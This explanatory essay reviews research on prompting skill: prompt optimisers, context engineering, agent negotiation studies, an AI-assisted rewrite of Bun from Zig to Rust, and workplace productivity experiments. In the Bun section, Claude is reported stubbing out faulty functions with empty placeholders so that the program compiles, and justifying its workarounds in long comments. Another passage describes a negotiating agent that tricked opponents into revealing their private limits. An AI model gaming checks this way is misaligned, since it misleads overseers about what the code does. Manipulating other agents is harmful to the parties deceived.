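In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of prompt on two newer models: a one-line prompt, a prompt that a person had written following standard advice, and a prompt produced by GEPA.

| Task and model | One-line prompt | Hand-written prompt | GEPA's prompt |
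|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2 | 87.2 | 90.8 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3.8-27B | 82.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| Questions about supplied texts, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.5 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| Questions about supplied texts, Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2 | 79.7 | 82.2 |

In mathematics, GEPA did better than the hand-written prompt on both models. On questions about texts, a one-line prompt did at least as well as any alternative, and the hand-written prompt was significantly worse. One hand-written prompt per task can't represent what every expert would write, but standard advice gave little or no advantage in these tests.

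Some of GEPA's gain in mathematics came from learning how to present answers. Its prompt for DeepSeek included instructions to give exact values instead of decimals and to format multiple-choice answers in a particular way, so some answers that had narrowly failed to match the expected ones now matched. This formatting is useful if another program has to read the answers, but it doesn't mean the model got better at mathematics.

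Anyone who tries many prompts on a few examples can also mistake luck for progress. If *m* prompts are really no better than the original, the best of them will still appear to improve the score by roughly

(σ/√n) × √(2 ln m)

where *n* is the number of examples and σ measures how much the difference between two prompts varies from one example to the next. In one mathematics test with 50 problems, 20 attempted revisions and σ = 0.24, this comes to about 8 percentage points. SkillOpt, another optimiser, seemed to have gained 6 points in that test. On new problems, it gained only 0.4. People who adjust prompts by hand run the same risk, often with far fewer examples.

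Better models may leave prompt optimisers little to improve. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, found no significant gain from four kinds of optimiser on Qwen3.8-flash, a model that reasons before answering. The model already solved all 60 problems from two years of a mathematics competition. On a set of 190 difficult science questions, the optimiser GEPA ran for 28 rounds without accepting any revisions, probably because the model lacked knowledge that instructions could not supply.

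The same study did find a gain for GPT-6 on a financial task, about a quarter of which came from GEPA working out the scoring rules. These results need some caution because the financial test had only 20 examples, and the reported gain of 0.14 doesn't match the printed scores of 0.70 and 0.89.

Choosing a better model can matter more than improving the prompt. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that in a mathematics contest for AI systems, a larger model scored 39.3 on average and a smaller one scored 31.0 with the same number of attempts. Changing the prompts moved scores by no more than about 2 points.

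Someone who compares models with a single prompt may choose the wrong one, because the ranking can change once the prompts are adjusted. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) describes tests in which the best model with basic prompts was no longer the best after the prompts were optimised. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started behind two other models on chess puzzles but overtook them after optimisation.

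Optimised prompts don't always work on other models. Prompts that GEPA tuned on Qwen3 8B still raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points. But *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) tested four improvements from Gemma 3 12B on two other models, where each one disappeared or became a loss. Prompts can also become too specific to the examples they were tuned on. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded a prompt from 5 lines to 195, many of them lessons about particular training tasks, and the longer prompt transferred badly to new tasks.

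Willison expected this kind of instability to keep human expertise valuable. But when a task's results can be scored reliably, a company can now rerun an optimiser for a few dollars. The company still needs someone to choose representative examples and check that the gains are real, though that work is more like ordinary testing than finding the right words.

### When there is no score

An optimiser only works if there is a way to tell good results from bad ones. This is easy for sorting emails, extracting dates from contracts or writing code that has to pass tests. In these cases a company can reuse the finished prompt thousands of times, so even a small improvement may be worth the cost.

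Optimisers are less useful for one-off tasks. The coffee roaster announcing a price rise doesn't have 200 earlier announcements with marks out of ten, and writing the email by hand would take less time than collecting them. The potter could measure sales, but a small shop might wait months for enough orders to compare two descriptions, and the season or the price could affect sales more than the wording.

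A language model could do the scoring instead, but the optimiser would then learn what that model scores highly, which may differ from what customers prefer. The disagreement over logos adds to the problem, because even a panel of people may not give consistent scores. A design firm could still use one client's ratings, or have its staff explain what is wrong with each draft. Agrawal and colleagues point out that GEPA can use such written comments. Someone who can judge the work would still have to write them.

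Newer software leaves users even less to write. *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from prompts to any text, including program code and the design of agents. Users can start with only a description of their goal, and the software writes the first version, but they still have to provide a program that scores the results. In one case, the system raised Gemini Flash's score on a set of visual puzzles with known answers from 32.5 to 89.5 per cent.

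### Could the model ask instead?

A model that asks questions can obtain facts that a rewriter would have to guess. If the coffee roaster types "Write an email telling our subscribers that prices are going up", the model could reply:

> What is the new price, when does it take effect, and can existing subscribers keep the old price for a while?

The roaster knows all of this and just forgot to include it. Answering takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of prompts, so questions should help inexperienced users most.

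There is little direct evidence on how well this works. In Ghosh's small study, letting the model ask questions first produced a little over half the improvement that filling in a checklist did. In the coding experiment by Hyun and colleagues, templates that made ChatGPT ask questions or offer alternatives wasted time.

The model also has to detect that something is missing. A missing price is obvious because the email needs one, but a missing constraint is harder to detect. The roaster doesn't want to promise that prices will hold for the rest of the year, and nothing in the request suggests this. A model could ask about every possible constraint, but few people would answer thirty questions to get an email.

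Some questions are hard for the user to answer. A first-time client may not know whether a logo should look traditional or modern before comparing two versions. An experienced designer would know which choices matter for beer labels and which can wait. A model's questions can remind the client that a choice exists, but the client still needs some basis for making it.

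## What becomes of the skill when AI works as an agent?

An agent can look up many of the facts that a chatbot would have to ask for. It works in a loop: it takes a step with a tool, such as opening a file or running a program, uses the result to choose the next step, and may go on like this for hours. Suppose the coffee roaster gives an agent access to the web shop and the subscriber list and types:

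> Put our prices up on 1 February. The new prices are in the attached spreadsheet. Update the shop and email all subscribers. Orders placed before then keep the old price. Change one product first and let me check it, and don't send the email until I've approved it.

The roaster no longer has to say how many subscribers there are or what a bag costs now. But the last sentence, which would be pointless with a chatbot that can't send anything, may now be the most important. Without it, 240 people could receive an email with a mistake before anyone at the firm had read it.

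Directing an agent involves more than writing. The user also decides which files and tools the agent may use, splits the work into checkable parts, and checks them, perhaps hours later. Even with clear instructions, the work needs checking. Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone on behalf of a buyer who had hoped to spend $500.

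### Context engineering, and how much of it software already does

By September 2025, developers had a new name for part of this work, context engineering. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as choosing and maintaining everything a model receives while it works. This includes the user's instructions as well as tool descriptions, file contents, and the record of what the agent has done so far.

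The choice matters because models get worse at recalling details as the context grows. Anthropic attributes this partly to how models relate every token (a word or piece of a word) to every other, so ten times as many tokens form a hundred times as many pairs. Anthropic advises finding the smallest set of informative tokens that produces the desired result.

Software had already taken over a good deal of this by the time Anthropic published its advice:

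| Task | How agents handle it |
|---|---|
| Finding the relevant files | The agent searches by name and content, and opens files when it needs them |
| Shortening a long history | The model summarises it and continues from the summary and the five files it used last |
| Remembering progress | The agent writes notes to a file and reads them later |
| Dividing up research | A lead agent gives parts of the work to other agents, which return short summaries |

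People still choose the agent's tools, write its standing instructions and pick a few representative examples. Anthropic recommends starting with a minimal prompt and adding instructions only where the agent fails. It also expects agents to rely less and less on people to select their context, and thinks the exact formatting of prompts is becoming less important.

This advice draws on Anthropic's experience with its own products and customers, and is for developers who build agents. An office worker who uses a finished agent may never do context engineering, but still has to tell the agent what to achieve.

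### Letting an agent bargain for you

Negotiation is a convenient test of how well people instruct agents, because the result is a number and the person can't step in halfway. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bargained over a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide. At a price of $20,500, for example, the seller gained $2,500 and the buyer $1,500. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything.

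All participants had the same information and the same goal. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles, saw good and bad examples, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. The bonus was a dollar for every $1,000 gained, averaged over the two roles.

Their results still differed widely, with many even splits and many failures to agree. The writers' personal characteristics explained about 16.9 per cent of the variation, while embeddings, evidently the text of the instructions represented as lists of numbers, explained 63 per cent. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports in its abstract that outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained directly. It calls the ability to make an agent pursue one's own aims "machine fluency", and suggests that this ability could become a new source of inequality.

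The 63 per cent figure is strong evidence that instructions matter, but it does not measure skill, because it covers every difference between the texts, including accidental ones. Long lists of numbers can also fit chance patterns. Evidence of a lasting skill would require the same people to do well again on other tasks and at other times. Bargaining over a price also differs from most work, because whatever one side gains the other loses. If everyone wrote better instructions, fewer negotiations would fail, but the average gain could not exceed $2,000 a side.

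A competition at MIT gives a better idea of what good instructions contain. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI agents that negotiate. The agents all ran on GPT-4o mini, so only their instructions differed. Participants practised on the sale of a lamp, got feedback on how their agents did in an unfamiliar sale, and later had five days to prepare their final instructions. The agents then negotiated with one another over a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer.

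The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth, from 0 to 100. In the negotiations with several issues to settle, the predicted chance of a deal under their statistical model was about 57 per cent for the coldest agents and about 73 per cent for the warmest. Among agents that reached a deal, the warmer ones scored slightly lower, by up to 61 points out of roughly 1,800. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to win by ruthless tactics and often failed to get a deal because the other side walked away.

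However, tone decided few individual negotiations, since warmth and dominance together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in points. In the rental and job negotiations, the agents that earned the most points had been instructed to prepare first by ranking their goals, estimating what the other side wanted and setting a limit beyond which they would walk away. The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared in a similar way. Another successful agent tricked its opponents into revealing their private limits, which will stop working if developers fix the weakness.

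The advice to prepare comes from negotiation textbooks, so the winner's advantage was at least partly domain expertise. That advantage may be smaller today, since models built to reason plan without being told to. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business students in scenarios from an MBA negotiation course. Adding software to structure the agents' reasoning helped some models much more than others.

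### When the model mattered more than the instructions

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests the opposite. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their answers shaped their agents' instructions. The agents then traded the employees' real belongings in four parallel markets. In two of these, each person was equally likely to be represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

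People with Opus completed about two more deals. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Asking for aggressive bargaining made no significant difference. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices.

The experiment had only 69 people, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. An asking price is also an instruction, and a more precise one than "negotiate hard". These sellers may have owned better things, but the result fits the earlier finding that facts and limits matter more than tone. The interview probably also narrowed the differences between people, because Claude asked everyone for the main facts, whereas the participants in *Agentic Interactions* had to think of everything themselves.

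That experiment also found that better models made little difference, perhaps because an upgrade helps most against a weaker opponent. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that stronger agents took more from weaker ones across more than 5,000 games between over 30 models. In retail negotiations described by Stanford HAI, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 per cent more.

People may not notice when an agent serves them badly. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Someone who can't tell a good result from a poor one has little chance of learning to give better instructions.

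### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

A much larger example of work with agents comes from programming. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must manage memory largely by hand. Mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before a program can run.

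*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes converting all 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. That estimate may be too low, since a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, and used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5.

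Sumner's main contributions were these:

| What Sumner contributed | What it depended on |
|---|---|
| Converting everything at once and keeping the old structure | Experience of an earlier conversion, done by hand |
| About three hours of discussion with Claude on how to express Zig patterns in Rust | Detailed knowledge of Bun's code |
| A trial run on 3 of the 1,448 files | Caution about expensive mistakes |
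| Separate copies of Claude to write code, look for faults and apply corrections | Knowing that authors review their own work badly |
| Changes to the procedure when the agents went wrong | Recognising bad code and its causes |
| A test suite with over a million checks | Years of earlier work on Bun |
| Confirming that the tests had run, reading much of the code and deciding when to accept it | Judging how much risk was acceptable |

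Very little of this work depended on wording. In the longest prompt he quotes, Sumner asks Claude in plain sentences to work out how long each piece of data must stay in memory, have two reviewers check the answer, and save the results for other agents to use. Such sentences are easy to write, but few people would know to ask for that analysis before converting any code.

Wording did cause one of the problems. When Sumner asked Claude to get all the parts of the program to compile (translate into a form the computer can run), Claude replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders. It also began adding long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problems stopped within a few hours. The rule was easy to write once Sumner had recognised what the long comments meant.

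Other problems needed technical solutions. Early on, the agents kept undoing one another's work, so Sumner banned certain commands. That fixed the interference, but progress was too slow, so Sumner split the work across four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each. Some tests used so much memory that asking the agents to be careful wasn't enough, and Sumner had the operating system enforce limits on it.

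The finished program passed every test but had 19 known new faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one kind of check runs in every version of a Zig program, but Rust leaves its equivalent out of the version that users receive. One of these checks also did useful work, so the users' version skipped that work too. The reviewing agents and the million checks both missed this fault.

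Willison (2026) called the project Sumner described "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". The project fits the view that experts get more from coding agents than novices do, but it can't establish how much more, because no novice attempted the same job with the same model. The job also suited agents unusually well. Unlike someone building a new product, they had the old program as a complete specification and tests that could detect most departures from it.

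The earlier experiment with 36 programmers is more useful for comparing people. The gap there was small on self-contained problems but very large on applications with connected parts. Among the Accenture developers, years of experience barely predicted how well they wrote prompts. But scoring prompts would have missed most of what Sumner contributed.

### Does an agent make good direction worth more?

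Agents raise the value of good direction because each instruction controls more work, and lower it because they can recover from poor instructions. A simple formula shows how these effects combine. Suppose an instruction governs *N* pieces of work and has a probability *p* of containing a flaw that spoils all of them. The agent finds and repairs a share *r* of the resulting errors, and each remaining error costs *c*. The expected cost is

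N × p × (1 − r) × c

A careless user has a higher probability *p* of giving a flawed instruction than a careful one. The expected difference in unrepaired errors between them is proportional to N(1 − r), where N is the number of pieces of work a flawed instruction affects and r is the share of errors repaired. Suppose that a flawed instruction to a chatbot affects 10 pieces of work and half of the errors are repaired, leaving five. If a flawed instruction to an agent affects 1,000 pieces and the agent repairs 99 per cent of the errors, ten remain, and careful direction is worth twice as much as with the chatbot. If the agent repairs 99.9 per cent, one remains, and careful direction is worth a fifth as much as with the chatbot.

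Whether an agent repairs an error depends largely on whether the error causes a visible failure. At one stage, the new version of Bun had about 16,000 compiler errors, but each came with a message, and the agents worked through them. But if the coffee roaster forgets to tell the agent that earlier orders keep the old price, no error message appears. The agent charges those customers the new price and reports that it has finished. The *AM-Bench* tests similarly found that vague or missing constraints barely affected completion but greatly reduced compliance.

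Because agents can look things up and try again, they have probably made careful phrasing and background information less valuable. It probably matters more now to know which limits to set and how to recognise a correct result, especially in work that no program can test. A marketing campaign, for example, has no equivalent of Bun's test suite, so its director has to notice the errors.

Users can also limit the damage by keeping *N* small at first, as Sumner did with three files and the roaster did with one product. Beginners can copy that habit at once. They can also copy much of Sumner's procedure, now that the account is public. A feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs such procedures, which saved Sumner from having to build that software first. People who copy the procedure still won't have Sumner's knowledge of Bun or the tests that made it safe to let 64 agents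 rewrite it.

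## Does AI narrow or widen productivity gaps between workers?

AI can narrow one productivity gap between workers while opening another. The ability gap, between people who are better and worse at the job itself, has always existed. There may now also be an AI-use gap, between people who get more and less out of AI. Sumner's knowledge of Bun gave him an advantage in ability over other programmers long before he used AI, and his skill at directing 64 copies of Claude is a newer advantage in AI use.

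Suppose four copywriters write product pages for an online shop:

| Copywriter | Pages a week without AI | Gain from AI | Pages a week with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong writer, good with AI | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Strong writer, poor with AI | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Weak writer, good with AI | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Weak writer, poor with AI | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The strong writers' average lead falls from 4 pages to 2. But the two writers who are good with AI now average 15.5 pages and the other two 10.5, a gap of 5 pages that didn't exist before. The gap between the most and least productive writers grows from 4 pages to 7. A researcher who grouped the writers by past performance would conclude that AI had halved inequality, while one who looked at the whole group would conclude that inequality had increased.

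The variance, a standard measure of spread, shows how both can be true. If *a* is what a person produces without AI and *g* is the gain from using it, then

Var(a + g) = Var(a) + Var(g) + 2 Cov(a, g)

The last term is negative when weaker workers gain more, which narrows the gaps between workers. Var(g) is larger when gains vary more from worker to worker, which widens the gaps. For the four copywriters, the three terms are 4, 7.5 and −4, so the variance rises from 4 to 7.5. Experiments usually show whether weaker or stronger workers gained more. They provide much less information about Var(g), because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI.

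### Five studies of AI at work

Five large studies cover very different jobs. Noy and Zhang gave short writing tasks to professionals such as marketers and grant writers (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed customer support staff whose firm was introducing a tool that suggests replies (*Generative AI at Work*, 2023). Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined trials with programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company (*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, 2025). Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026). Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024).

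| Study | People | Tool | Average effect | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 40% less time, 18% higher quality | People with low grades on an earlier task |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support staff | Reply suggestions based on GPT-3 | 15% more problems solved per hour | The least skilled fifth, who solved 36% more |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 programmers | GitHub Copilot | 26% more tasks completed | Less experienced programmers |
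| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | GPT-4 | About 32% higher quality on suitable tasks, but 19 points fewer correct answers on an unsuitable one | The weaker half, on suitable tasks |
| Otis and colleagues | 640 business owners | Adviser based on GPT-4 | No clear effect | Owners of stronger businesses |

Four of the studies assigned access to the AI at random. The support firm introduced it in stages, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in workers' productivity after they got it with the change among workers still waiting for it. A small randomised pilot at the same firm gave similar results.

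The estimated average effect for programmers has a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 46 per cent.

All of these tools are old. The support firm introduced its tool mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, the writing experiment ran in early 2023, and the consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023. The Copilot trials ran between 2022 and 2024, according to Peng's (2024) registry entry.

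### Tools that need almost no prompting

The support tool follows conversations between customers and staff and suggests what staff should say next, without anyone having to write a prompt. Its developers trained it on past conversations and gave more weight to those of the best performers, so new employees received suggestions modelled on what experienced colleagues would say. Employees with two months in the job who had the tool did as well as those with over six months who didn't.

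The most skilled fifth of workers had little to learn from suggestions based on their own habits. Their productivity didn't change significantly, but they resolved slightly fewer problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool may have distracted them or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one.

Copilot also completed code as programmers typed, without being asked. MIT Sloan reports that less experienced programmers were more likely to adopt it and gained more from it. More recent evidence on programmers is mixed. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports evidence that the most experienced developers at Google benefit most from AI coding tools. Newer tools can take on whole tasks, so knowing what to ask for and how to check the result may matter more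 than it did with code completion.

Participants in the writing experiment had to prompt ChatGPT, but the tasks made this easy. Noy and Zhang point out that the tasks could be described in short, self-contained prompts. A participant could paste in the instructions for a press release and get a usable draft.

About a third of the people with access to ChatGPT said they submitted its first answer unedited. Another 53 per cent said they edited it, but they spent an average of only 3.3 minutes working after pasting in the text. Spending more time after pasting didn't lead to better grades, and people who used ChatGPT scored no higher than its raw output did.

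The ability gap shrank largely because nearly everyone who used ChatGPT handed in similar work that it had written. The correlation between people's grades on the first and second tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it. Because users added so little of their own, differences in how well they used AI had little room to affect their grades.

Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, argue that a simple interface moves complexity from the user to specialists, including prompt engineers. One of their examples is Morgan Stanley's Debrief, which gives the bank's advisers a summary, a draft email and updated client records about forty seconds after a client meeting. A few specialists skilled in prompting can then serve thousands of advisers, who don't need that skill themselves.

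### Why weaker businesses lost

In a study of Kenyan business owners, half could ask an AI adviser anything through WhatsApp, and the other half received an ordinary business guide, which hardly anyone used. In the version published as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser made businesses that had been below average do nearly 10 per cent worse, while it may have made the others do over 15 per cent better.

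The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain. In an early version of the paper from February 2024, Otis and colleagues reported p-values of 0.007 for the loss and 0.07 for the gain. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant. The figures come from surveys in which owners reported their own sales and profits.

The weaker and stronger business owners asked similar numbers and kinds of questions, got similar advice, and were about equally likely to change something because of it. But the average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, and the groups acted on different ones. Weaker owners tended to choose generic advice, such as cutting prices or advertising more, while stronger owners found ideas that suited their businesses. An internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

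Generic advice can be harmful. Suppose a car wash charges 300 shillings and each wash costs 200, leaving a profit of 100. If the owner cuts the price by 10 per cent, the profit per wash falls to 70, and the business needs 43 per cent more customers to earn what it did before. Cutting prices could still be right for a car wash that stands empty half the day. The adviser can suggest a price cut to any car wash, but the owner has to know whether theirs is busy or idle.

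In the February 2024 version of their paper, Otis and colleagues attributed the losses to weaker owners asking for help with harder tasks. They later attributed the losses to the choice of advice instead. Both explanations come from exploratory analysis of messages and survey answers, so they are less certain than the difference in results.

The adviser's design also made prompting easier than with an ordinary chatbot. The researchers had already written instructions that described small Kenyan businesses and told the model to offer three to five practical suggestions each time. An owner could learn more about a suggestion just by typing its number. These instructions probably reduced the differences between skilled and unskilled prompt writers, much as Claude's interviews did in Anthropic's market experiment. The results show that judgement can create a large gap when people ask similar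 questions, but not how large the gap would be if everyone had to write full prompts alone.

### Consultants who learned about prompting

The consultants' experiment is the only one of the five that tested teaching people to prompt. Dell'Acqua and colleagues divided the consultants into three groups. One had no AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 and an overview of prompt engineering, with videos and documents on how to use GPT-4 well.

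About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks for developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do these well from simple prompts.

The others had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone pasted in the instructions and materials. The spreadsheet looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer.

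| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: standard deviation of quality | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand task: coherence and persuasiveness out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Brand task: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the shoe tasks, the overview added less than 0.2 points to the 1.3 points that people gained from GPT-4 alone, so access to the tool accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the total improvement. The extra gain was statistically significant with the original graders, but not at the usual 5 per cent level when students of product and industrial design graded the same work.

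On the brand task, people who had received the overview were wrong about 11 percentage points more often than those who had only GPT-4, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The overview group also spent significantly less time on the task, and graders who didn't know the right answer tended to find their recommendations more persuasive. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". The overview may have made this worse by increasing their confidence in the tool.

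If so, prompting skill without judgement can reduce productivity, and a manager may not notice because a wrong recommendation written with AI reads better than a right one written without it. The experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary work, since it included only one such task, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 failed at it. A current model might well solve that task, but consultants would still have to recognise the tasks that model fails at.

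The shoe tasks also show the difference between the ability gap and the overall spread. Consultants who had done worse on an earlier task gained more from GPT-4 than those who had done better. Some of this would have happened without AI, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time. The comparison included only people who had AI, so it can't separate that effect from GPT-4's. Yet the overall spread in quality was larger among consultants with GPT-4 than among those without it. For the GPT-4 group that didn't get the overview, the increase was larger than chance would be likely to produce.

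So AI improved the weaker half's performance without making the consultants as a whole more alike. The new differences may reflect how well people prompted, but they could also come from how much of the work they gave to GPT-4 or how carefully they checked its output. Quality varied less in the group given the overview than in the group given only GPT-4. This could mean that teaching helped the least skilled users most, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

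### Newer studies, and what people can do without AI

Reviews now treat both narrowing and widening gaps as normal. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, classified tasks by how much knowledge and context they require, how clear the goal is and how much their parts depend on one another. Inexperienced workers tend to benefit more on simple tasks, but on complex tasks some studies find larger gains for weaker workers and others for stronger ones. More than 70 per cent of the experiments used simple tasks, so the research as a whole probably overstates how much AI narrows gaps in jobs whose tasks have vague goals and interdependent parts.

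Studies inside one company are also limited because they compare people the employer has already selected. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, avoided this by recruiting 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 with different levels of education. Participants solved a business problem, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then did another task without AI.

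The AI assistant narrowed the gap between people with more and less education. When people lost access to it, a sizeable gap returned, although less educated people kept part of their gain. Gálvez and Lombardi conclude that AI evens out how well people do a task, but their underlying abilities still affect what they can do alone and how well they use the tool.

Support staff also kept some of their gains without the suggestion tool. During outages, people who had used it for a few months dealt with customers faster than they had before getting it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start. Outages were rare, so the estimates are rough.

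Other recent experiments suggest that the effect depends on how people use AI while they learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers. AI improved the lawyers' drafts, but in a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers who had used it did better than colleagues who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly. Apparently, some had learned faster with AI, while others had used it instead of practicing.

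Yao also summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI scored lower on average in a quiz afterwards. Among them, those who asked for explanations still learned the library, while those who asked AI to write or fix the code scored far lower. The programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in learning.

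Yao's study followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It inferred AI use from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of AI use improved slightly more slowly, by about 6 per cent of the average gain. People who had qualified for contests that ban AI showed no significant link. These signs are indirect evidence, since people may also solve problems at the first attempt because the problems are easy.

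If these results hold in ordinary jobs, differences in how people use AI could lead to differences in ability. Two junior lawyers might hand in equally good drafts for a year even though only one of them could tell when a draft was wrong, and an employer who saw only the drafts would not know which one.

AI's effect on the gap also depends on the type of work. In a design experiment by Hou and colleagues, which Yao also describes, using AI to brainstorm made everyone more creative, but using it to carry out the design helped only the novices and slowed experts down.

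### How much comes down to prompting skill?

None of these studies reports how much of the variation in gains is due to prompting skill. Dell'Acqua and colleagues come closest. Whether consultants had AI, and whether they got the overview, explained 61.0 per cent of the variation in the quality of their work on the shoe tasks. Adding past performance and personal characteristics raised this to 64.2 per cent. Adding seven survey answers about AI, including how familiar people were with prompt engineering and how often they used ChatGPT, raised it only to 64.6 per cent.

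That is a very small contribution, but it understates what prompting skill could explain. The answers were self-ratings, which are a poor guide to skill, and few people had much practice by mid-2023. A third of these consultants also worked without AI in the experiment, so their skill with it could not have affected their work.

Previous experience with ChatGPT made no detectable difference in Kenya either, though 80 per cent of the owners had never used generative AI. In other settings, Anand and Idan found that AI interaction competence predicted who gained, and Anthropic found that experienced users had slightly more successful conversations. Neither study separated skill at prompting from skill at checking answers or choosing suitable tasks.

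The other influences were larger where researchers could measure them:

- **Choice of task.** The same version of GPT-4 raised the quality of consultants' work by about 30 per cent on the shoe tasks and made them less likely to get the brand task right.
- **Judgement.** Stronger and weaker Kenyan businesses ended up about 25 percentage points apart in their response to the adviser, after similar questions and similar advice.
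- **Willingness to use the tool.** Support staff who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month gained about 10 per cent in productivity, while those who followed the most gained close to 25 per cent. Some of this may be because the suggestions suited certain people's work better.

Willingness to use AI also affects whether people gain from it. Two months after the writing experiment, 42 per cent of those who had been offered ChatGPT were using it in their jobs, compared with 27 per cent of the others, so a single short introduction had a lasting effect. About a third of the people who weren't using it said that it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge of their customers or products. Some of them may have been right, but others could perhaps have supplied that knowledge in the prompt, so their apparent unwillingness may partly be a lack of prompting skill.

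Most of the tools and tasks in these studies also required little prompting skill, so differences in that skill could have little effect on the results. Results differed far more in a small programming experiment by Hyun and colleagues, where people had to guide ChatGPT through connected parts of an application.

An experiment could separate skill at prompting from skill at judging the answers. All participants would write prompts for an open-ended business problem, but half would receive the answers to a skilled user's prompts instead of their own. Everyone would then decide which advice to use. If weaker participants did nearly as well as stronger ones with the skilled user's answers, most of the gap would be due to prompting. If they still chose bad advice, such as a price cut their business couldn't afford, better prompts would not have helped them.

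## Do employers pay more for prompting skill?

In *The Value of Prompting Skills*, Fleck, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested whether employers value prompting skill enough to offer higher pay for it. They had managers at 992 German firms choose between job applicants.

### What German employers would pay

The study used a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly pick one of two options that differ in several ways. This usually shows more than asking employers whether they value a skill, because saying yes costs them nothing. The managers imagined hiring a skilled worker with vocational training, relevant expertise and at least five years' experience. Each was shown up to eight pairs of applicants, such as this one:

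| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting skill | High | Low |
| Skills for the occupation | Match the vacancy | Match the vacancy |
| Social skills | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Gender | Female | Female |
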